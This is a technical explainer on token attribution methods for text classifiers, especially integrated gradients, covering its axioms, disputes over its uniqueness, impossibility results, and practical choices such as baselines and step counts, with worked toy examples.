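# Integrated gradients, sampling and occlusion, and other token attribution methods in explanation-driven training

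## What a token attribution score measures

A token attribution method explains a text classifier's output for a given text by assigning each token (a word or piece of a word) a number for how much it contributed to that output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which adds up the output's rates of change along a straight line from an uninformative baseline input to the actual one. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced sampling and occlusion (SOC), which masks a word and averages the effect over many sampled replacements of its neighbours. Researchers use these scores to inspect finished classifiers and, in explanation-driven training, to change the classifier.

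### Text classifiers and their outputs

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Software splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. A neural network takes the embeddings as input, and different networks combine them differently. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) uses a convolutional network, which slides a set of filters over neighbouring words and keeps each filter's strongest response in the document. Jin and colleagues used two other kinds, LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM processes the tokens in order and passes its last internal state to the prediction layer. A Transformer such as BERT mixes information between all the tokens in every layer, and its prediction layer takes the final vector of a special marker token that stands for the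 whole text.

The prediction layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_k = exp(x_k) / Σ_j exp(x_j), where x_k is the logit of class k. With two classes and the second logit fixed at 0, raising the first logit from 0 to 2 increases the first class's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 2 to 4 increases the probability only to 0.98. A word can therefore have a large effect on the logit and a small effect on the probability. Attribution studies differ in which of the two they explain, and Arras and colleagues chose the logit.

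The gradient of a logit is the list of its rates of change with respect to each number in the input. If the entry for some embedding coordinate is 3, raising that coordinate by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Training also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to the network's weights. An optimiser computes the gradient of a loss, a measure of error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

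### Scores, signs and rankings

Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution for a function F at an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), relative to a baseline x′, as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). In a text classifier, each xᵢ is one coordinate of one embedding, which means nothing to a reader, so the usual practice is to add up the scores of each token's coordinates. The definition does not specify what counts as a contribution. Attribution methods define it differently, and some use no baseline.

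A positive score means that the token counted towards a given class, and a negative score means that it counted against that class. Each score applies to one text and one class, so the same word can get a different score in another sentence. Ranking tokens by signed score can give a different order from ranking them by absolute value.

### A toy classifier and occlusion

A sentiment classifier for texts made of two possible words is enough to show where the difficulties lie. Let n be 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise, let g do the same for "good", and let the logit for "positive" be

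F(n, g) = g − 2ng.

An empty text scores 0, "not" alone scores 0, "good" alone scores +1, and "not good" scores −1. The score is therefore g − 2ng, where g and n are 1 when "good" and "not", respectively, are present and 0 when they are absent. The term −2ng is an interaction, meaning an effect of the two words together beyond the sum of their separate effects.

Occlusion is the most direct way to score a word: mask it and see how much the output changes. The score of token i is F(x) − F(x without i). For "not good" this gives

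- "not": F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) = −1 − 1 = −2
- "good": F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) = −1 − 0 = −1

The occlusion scores sum to −3, although the output is −1. Each score is correct by itself, since deleting "not" raises the output by 2 and deleting "good" raises it by 1. But deleting either word also removes the interaction between them, so occlusion counts the interaction's full −2 in both scores. "Good" therefore gets a negative score, and a person looking for the words that made the text negative would find it on the list. The ranking also depends on whether the words are sorted by signed value, which puts "good" above "not", or by size, which puts it below.

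The same thing happens with real text. Jin and colleagues point out that in the phrase "not interesting", occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because the phrase becomes less negative without it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, setting any one input to zero changes the output by 24, so the three scores add up to 72, three times the output. The paper still uses occlusion, which it calls leave-one-out, as the reference for checking faster methods, because occlusion depends only on what the classifier outputs and not on how its programmers arranged the computation. Its drawback is that it needs one extra run of the classifier for every token.

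### How the other main methods score tokens

**Plain gradient.** The simplest fast method takes the gradient of the logit with respect to a token's embedding and reduces it to one number, for instance by summing the absolute or squared entries. One backward pass scores all the tokens. In the toy classifier, the slopes are −2 for "not" and −1 for "good", so taking absolute values gives 2 and 1 and loses the sign. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that such scores explain the derivative of the logit rather than the logit itself, so they pick out tokens for which a slight change would change the logit. A word that has pushed the output onto a plateau, where small changes have no effect, gets a gradient of zero.

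**Gradient times input.** In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. The gradient is a deep network's closest equivalent to a coefficient, so this method multiplies the gradient by the embedding, coordinate by coordinate, and sums the products. For "not good", the gradients are ∂F/∂n = −2g = −2 and ∂F/∂g = 1 − 2n = −1, and both inputs are 1, so the scores are −2 and −1, which again sum to −3. They match the occlusion scores because F is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so the slope at the input equals the change in F from 0 to 1. Deep networks are not linear in this way, so the two methods generally give different scores.

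**Attention weights and attention rollout.** Each layer of a Transformer mixes the tokens' vectors, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. A common method is to score each token by the weight the marker token places on it in the top layer, averaged over that layer's attention heads. But by that layer, each position already carries information from many words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural and compared its attention weights with occlusion scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth.

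Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the connection that carries a token's own vector forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across all the layers. In the sixth layer this raised the correlation to 0.71. The gain was much smaller on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned for film-review sentiment, where the top-layer correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout leaves out other parts of the network, including the feed-forward layers and the value vectors that attention mixes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the network's internal states evolve. Attention scores are also never negative and usually have no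 tie to a particular class, so they cannot show that "not" counted against "positive".

**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs no access to the network's internals. LIME deletes random sets of words from the text, records the classifier's probability for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model keeps only a limited number of words, and their coefficients are the scores. A linear model can miss interactions between words. If LIME fitted the toy classifier's four possible texts with equal weight, it would give "not" −1, "good" 0 and the empty text 0.5. The fitted value for "not good" would then be −0.5, but the classifier outputs −1.

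**Shapley values.** This method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Add the words to an empty text one at a time, note how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. If "not" arrives first it adds 0 and "good" then adds −1; if "good" arrives first it adds +1 and "not" then adds −2. The averages are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", which sum to the output. For a text of M tokens the formula is

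φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of the other tokens and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that, among methods whose scores add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the scores account for the whole output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises or preserves its effect in every context. The number of sets doubles with every token, to over a million for a text of twenty, so practical versions sample. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression recovers the Shapley values if particular weights replace the ones its designers chose by rule of thumb.

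**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the logit of one class and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, to the embeddings. At a linear layer, each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution in the forward pass, and the total stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the network's constant terms absorb. Products need another rule, and the choice of rule changes the scores. In "not good", the term g receives +1 and the term −2ng receives −2. Splitting the −2 equally between the two words gives "not" −1 and "good" 0. Treating n as a constant, as some versions of LRP treat attention weights, gives "not" 0 and "good" −1. Both pairs sum to −1. The scores also depend on how the computation is arranged. Using the equal-split rule on the product of 2, 3 and 4, You et al. obtained scores of 6, 6 and 12 when the network multiplied the first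 two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 when it multiplied the last two first.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Even a two-word text can receive many different attributions, so we need a standard for judging them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

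Token attribution scores can correctly describe what a classifier relies on even when the highlighted words have nothing to do with the subject. In the LIME study, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one of these posts, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation is absurd as an account of what makes a text atheist, but there is good reason to think it described the classifier correctly. On web pages about the same two subjects, gathered from other sources, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. The researchers trained a second version after removing many of the words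 that would not carry over, and it did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). An explanation that highlighted "God" and "church" would have satisfied most readers but hidden the original classifier's reliance on message headers.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. The same applies to human rationales, the tokens a person has marked as the reason for a label, because agreement with them measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to fail on some inputs, since it simplifies the model, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls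 faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests are indirect, rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

### From scores to training

Explanation-driven training begins by computing attribution scores for training texts. If the optimiser uses these scores directly, the attribution method must be differentiable and fast enough to run at every update. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, for example, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained with top-layer attention, attention rollout and gradient times input, and used slower methods only for analysis afterwards.

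A program can then measure how far the scores are from a target, such as a human rationale or a score of zero for a word that should not matter. Or a person can look at the highlighted words and say which are wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the second approach with the newsgroup classifier. Ten crowd workers each saw ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each post, and marked the words that the classifier should not use.

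The last step is to update the model. If the target is numerical, developers add a second term to the training objective, the explanation loss, which grows with the distance between the scores and the target. If they have human corrections, they can change the data and retrain, as Ribeiro and colleagues did by deleting the marked words. More workers then corrected the retrained classifiers over two further rounds, and average accuracy on the web pages rose.

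The attribution method affects what the classifier learns. Suppose a developer sets a target attribution of zero for "good" in the text "not good". The word's Shapley value is already zero, so the explanation loss is zero and doesn't change the classifier. Its occlusion score is −1, which adds a penalty that the optimiser can remove by weakening the interaction from −2ng to −ng. "Not good" would then score 0, and the classifier would no longer count it as negative.

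## Integrated gradients: the definition and what its axioms prove

Attribution scores are hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of how much each word contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty network or unnatural test inputs. They therefore proposed axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have, and designed integrated gradients (IG) to satisfy them.

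### The formula

For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the IG score of input coordinate i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to coordinate i at that point, and integrating over α gives the average slope along the line. The score multiplies this average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the change in coordinate i from baseline to input, so it has the same units as the output. A coordinate with the same value in the baseline and the input therefore gets a score of zero. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding as the baseline.

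With a baseline of zero, IG differs from gradient times input only in using the average slope instead of the slope at the input. This matters where the output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the gradient at the input is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an IG score of 1.

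In the toy classifier F(n, g) = g − 2ng, the baseline is the empty text (0, 0) and "not good" is (1, 1). IG needs values in between, so n and g both equal α along the line, as if each word were partly present. The scores are

- "not": ∫₀¹ (−2α) dα = −1
- "good": ∫₀¹ (1 − 2α) dα = 0

The scores sum to −1, which is the output. The slope for "good" is positive on the first half of the line and negative on the second, and the two halves cancel, so its score is zero. This equals the +1 that "good" contributes alone plus half of the −2 interaction. Deleting "good" still moves the output from −1 to 0, so a score of zero does not mean that the classifier ignores the word.

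### The axioms

IG satisfies all of these properties:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: a feature on which the output does not depend gets zero. (The 2017 paper's name for this is "sensitivity(b)".)
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.
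- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness: the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).
- Symmetry preservation: suppose that swapping two features never changes the output. If the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows. LRP and a related method, DeepLift, avoid that failure by working backward through the network with finite differences instead of slopes, but they violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

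- A = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- B = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

Networks A and B have the same output everywhere, and at the input (3, 1) that output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLift compares each unit's value at the input with its value at the baseline. In A, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises by 2 while the output rises by 1, so DeepLift halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to get 1.5 and −0.5. In B, both rise by 1, and the scores are 2 and −1. The chain rule lets a program pass slopes backward through intermediate steps without changing the result, but it does not hold for the finite differences that DeepLift uses.

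IG depends only on the slopes of the function as a whole, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they are built. Linearity holds because the derivative and the integral of a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sums of their derivatives and integrals. Dummy holds because, if the function doesn't depend on an input, its slope with respect to that input is zero at every point of the line.

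### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right.

The completeness theorem requires some smoothness, and ReLU networks have kinks. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that completeness can fail even when F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed was enough. For example, Cantor's staircase function climbs continuously from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under stronger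 conditions that suit common networks. F must be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input, and it must be differentiable at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. The second condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so IG is undefined there.

The 2017 paper also treats sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this is true of IG but not of all attribution methods. A method could satisfy completeness by crediting the whole change in output to a feature that never changed. IG gives such a feature zero attribution because it multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

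### Other paths and Shapley values

The same derivation works for any smooth route from the baseline to the input. For a path γ with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, the score of coordinate i is

∫₀¹ [ ∂F(γ(α)) / ∂xᵢ ] · γᵢ′(α) dα,

where γᵢ′ is the speed at which coordinate i moves. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. All of them satisfy completeness, but they divide the total differently. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the dependence with the function x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. Any rising curve divides the unit square into two parts with a total area of 1, and the diagonal divides it equally.

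Each order of arrival in the Shapley calculation is also a path that switches the features to their input values one at a time, so Shapley values are an average over paths. In the toy classifier, the Shapley values equal the IG scores because the interaction is a plain product of two features.

Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values disagree on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ equals α and x₂ equals 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and IG gives them scores of 1 and 0. To compute Shapley values, we switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and average over both orders. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ switches, so x₂ gets the whole rise of 1. In the other order, x₁ gets the whole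 rise, so each input's average score is ½.

Lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 wouldn't change the output, which supports giving x₁ all the credit. But setting either feature to its baseline would bring the output down to 0, which supports dividing the credit equally. Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Symmetry preservation doesn't decide between them, because it applies only when the two features have equal values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference "somewhat subjective".

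The choice between IG and Baseline Shapley, the version of the Shapley value in which absent features take their baseline values, depends on one further axiom. According to *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021), IG satisfies proportionality, while Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity. The paper lists the same axioms for both otherwise.

Proportionality requires that when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, each score is proportional to the feature's value. For the function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 3), IG gives ¼ and ¾, as required, while Baseline Shapley gives ½ each. Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its score. IG violates this on min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 0.5), x₂ is the smaller input and its IG score is 0.5, but raising x₂ to 3 reduces that score to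 0. Its Baseline Shapley score rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue for IG with a more lopsided function, x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂. At (2, 2) with a baseline of zero, the output is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values divide it equally, because the output is zero if either feature is zero. IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the total, because the function multiplies by x₁ 100 times and by x₂ once, and they consider this split fairer.

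"Shapley value" also refers to several methods. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that these methods differ in how they use the model and the training data, and give very different results. Some give non-zero scores to features the model never uses. A proof that Shapley values are the only scores with certain properties therefore doesn't determine which version to compute.

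### The dispute over uniqueness

Besides claiming that IG satisfies its axioms, Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They made an exception for averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, which can satisfy the same axioms. Later work found counterexamples to both uniqueness claims.

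The claim about path methods came from economics, where Eric Friedman proved a similar theorem in 2004 about cost sharing, which means dividing the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that his theorem covers only smooth cost functions that never fall as demand rises, and only cost shares that are never negative. A classifier's output can fall as an input rises, and attribution scores can be negative. Friedman's theorem also covers only monotone paths, on which each coordinate moves in one direction. Without his restrictions, a method that uses a path that doubles back also satisfies the four axioms.

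For example, a path for the function x₁x₂ could go once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They sum to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising x₁ never lowers the output. No average over monotone paths can produce that result. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths of some kind. They found the same flaw in a later proof by Sundararajan and Najmi that only IG satisfies a different set of axioms.

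The claim about symmetry fails because the axiom applies only to features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler one, in which coordinate i follows

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Two coordinates with the same starting and ending values have the same exponent, so they stay equal along the path and get equal scores from a symmetric function. Coordinates that cover different distances move at different rates. For x₁x₂ at (1, ½) with a baseline of zero, the straight line gives each feature 0.25, but this path gives x₁ 0.4 and x₂ 0.1.

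Lerma and Lucas describe their own counterexample as artificial and would not give up the straight line without justification. But researchers have also designed curved paths for practical purposes. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network to reduce noise in the scores, and argues in an appendix that the method preserves symmetry. Because the path changes with the network, linearity no longer holds in general.

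The repairs add axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues introduced non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. They proved that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof covers smooth networks, and they extend it to ReLU networks where the path integrals exist. Shapley values are also such an average, so these axioms alone don't single out IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four ways to do so.

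| Candidates | Axioms that only IG satisfies together | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Smooth and ReLU |
| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Smooth and ReLU |
| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | Smooth and ReLU |
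| All methods that use a baseline | Division of products in proportion to their exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation | Smooth only |

Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged. It rules out the curved paths above because it forces a method to use the same path for every input and baseline, stretched to fit. Symmetry preservation makes the path straight when all features go from 0 to 1, so it must also be straight for every other input and baseline.

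Symmetric monotonicity compares features across networks. Suppose one network's output rises at least as steeply with feature j as another network's output rises with feature i, everywhere between the baseline and the input. Then j's score divided by the distance j moved must be at least as large as i's score divided by the distance i moved. Continuity under Taylor approximation requires that, as polynomials approximate a smooth function ever more closely, their scores approach the function's scores.

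These proofs restore the uniqueness of IG, but the added axioms are less intuitive than completeness or dummy. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural in cost sharing, where one investor's dollar is worth the same as another's. The coordinates of a word embedding are not interchangeable like dollars, so there is little reason to require proportionality when attributing a text classifier's output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that a single best attribution method exists, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

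### What the axioms do not guarantee

None of the axioms prevents the scores from changing abruptly. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLU or max functions, a small change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the IG scores. For the function max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives x₁ all the credit at (1, 0.99) and none at (0.99, 1), although the output is 1 at both points. If the network's gradient changes gradually, they can bound how fast the scores change.

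The axioms also do not guarantee that scores predict what would happen if someone edited the text. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes attribution from causal analysis, which concerns how a prediction would change under an intervention on a feature. It classes all gradient-based scores as associations relative to a chosen reference. The scores are causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

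Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger result about methods that are complete and linear, including IG and Shapley values. Suppose a user must decide from the scores alone whether a network's output rises or falls as a feature increases within some range of its current value. Let p be the probability of answering "rising" when the output rises, and q the probability of answering "falling" when it falls, each for the least favourable network. They show that p + q ≤ 1 for any rule the user applies. Flipping a coin or always answering "rising" achieves p + q = 1.

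The theorem requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its current value and the baseline puts some weight outside the range in question. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values. The second is that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

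An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and falls back to 1. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both networks, although at the input the first network's output is rising and the second's is falling. If a network has several features but its output depends on only one of them, linearity reduces the problem to this case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some network in the class has both.

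A positive score therefore does not show that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a medical study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for a cancer trial had no effect on the measured survival risk.

The plain gradient does better on this question. If the range is small enough, it can distinguish without error between a network that responds to the feature and one that hardly does. The same gradient fails the sensitivity axiom on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) because it measures only the effect of small changes to x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, since small changes have no effect there, while IG measures the effect of moving from the baseline of 0 to 2, which raises the output by 1.

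The theorem concerns the worst-case network, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that scores can also mislead for very simple functions. For functions of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, and for a certain class of baseline distributions, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. They trained small ReLU networks on the tabular data and convolutional networks on the images, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. IG and Shapley values performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method was clearly better than chance on images.

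The result applies only partly to text. Embeddings are continuous, so the theorem applies to small changes to an embedding. It doesn't directly apply to deleting a word, which is a large change, often all the way to the baseline. IG can fail for deletion too, as the zero score of "good" in the toy classifier shows.

In explanation-driven training, reducing a word's IG score to zero therefore does not guarantee that the classifier ignores the word, because the optimiser can also reach zero by making positive and negative slopes cancel along the line. The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that training tends to find them.

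Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. To find out whether a feature matters within a range δ, the user samples n values in the range and checks whether the output changes by more than ε for any of them. If the output changes by at most L times the change in the input, this test never gives a false positive, and it detects a real effect with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. In their example with ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

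*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that the theorem is unsurprising, because nobody expects a linear summary to describe a highly non-linear model. It presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. The objection is only partly fair. The theorem needs a rich class of possible networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples are simple networks with only a few straight pieces. They have also been criticized for offering no way forward, but they do propose a test by repeated runs, although it takes too much computation for routine use.

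*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about feature rankings, including a version checked by the Lean proof assistant. It concerns strongly correlated features, which equally accurate models can rely on to different degrees. If one model relies more on the first of two such features and another relies more on the second, any single ranking must be wrong for one of them. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change when developers retrain the classifier, even if its accuracy stays the same.

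## Integrated gradients on text: baselines, steps and paths

Applying the IG formula to text requires turning the words into numbers, choosing a baseline to represent missing words, approximating the integral, and combining thousands of coordinate scores into one score per word. Several of these choices can change which word ranks first.

### From text to ranked words

*Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset*, a tutorial from the machine learning software company Seldon, applies IG to a convolutional network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. The program cuts each review to 100 words and looks up a 50-number embedding for each word, so a review becomes 5,000 numbers. It creates a baseline of the same size, computes the gradient of the predicted class's probability at 50 points between the baseline and the review, and takes a weighted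 average. It then multiplies each coordinate's average gradient by the difference between the review's value and the baseline's, and adds up the 50 resulting scores for each word.

Adding up a token's coordinate scores keeps the sign and preserves completeness. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) instead take the length of each token's vector of scores (the square root of the sum of squares), which is never negative. The two rules can rank tokens differently. If one token's coordinates score +3 and −3 and another's score +1 and +1, the sums are 0 and 2, but the lengths are about 4.2 and 1.4.

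BERT-type classifiers often split a word into several tokens, whose scores must be merged to give one score for the word. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, ran IG on BERTAgent, which rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. BERTAgent builds on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, whose tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three pieces. The researchers add the pieces' scores, which again preserves completeness but favours words with many pieces. A word with three pieces scoring 0.2 each gets 0.6 and outranks a one-piece word scoring 0.5, whereas averaging would give it 0.2 and rank it lower.

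The input also contains special tokens that mark its start and end or pad it to a fixed length. Aghababaei and colleagues leave these unchanged in the baseline, so they get a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues do the same with the start and end markers of a translation model. If the baseline replaces the special tokens too, they can receive part of the total attribution, and the words' scores can change because the path starts from a different point.

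The last choice is how to use the sign of each score. Aghababaei and colleagues rank words by absolute value when they test which ones matter. For display, they set a score to zero if its sign disagrees with the text's overall rating. They combine the scores of grammatically linked words, because in "not lazy" the word "not" gets most of the score. They also hide scores below the average. Three psychologists later judged texts highlighted with these processed scores, so their ratings do not apply to the raw IG scores.

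### The number of steps

A program can't compute the slope at every point on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and use the slope at the end of each one:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

In the toy classifier F(n, g) = g − 2ng, the slopes for "not good" at step k of m are −2k/m for "not" and 1 − 2k/m for "good". Their averages over all m steps are −(1 + 1/m) and −1/m, respectively.

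| Steps | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 50 | −1.02 | −0.02 | −1.04 |
| Exact integral | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With 5 steps, "good" appears to count against the positive class, although its exact score is zero. Evaluating both slopes once, at the midpoint, removes this error and gives exactly −1 and 0, because the slopes change at a constant rate along the line. The Gauss–Legendre rule in Seldon's example extends this idea to more points, unevenly spaced and weighted so that the result is exact for polynomials up to a certain degree.

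The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed scores and F(x) − F(x′). Here it is 40% of the change in output with 5 steps and 4% with 50. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the gap and add steps if it is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the gap within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for the translation model because that model was highly non-linear.

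A small gap doesn't mean that each score is accurate, because errors can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, five steps give scores of 1.2 and −1.2 instead of 1 and −1, but the gap is still zero. The check also can't detect a poor baseline, since the exact scores satisfy completeness for any baseline.

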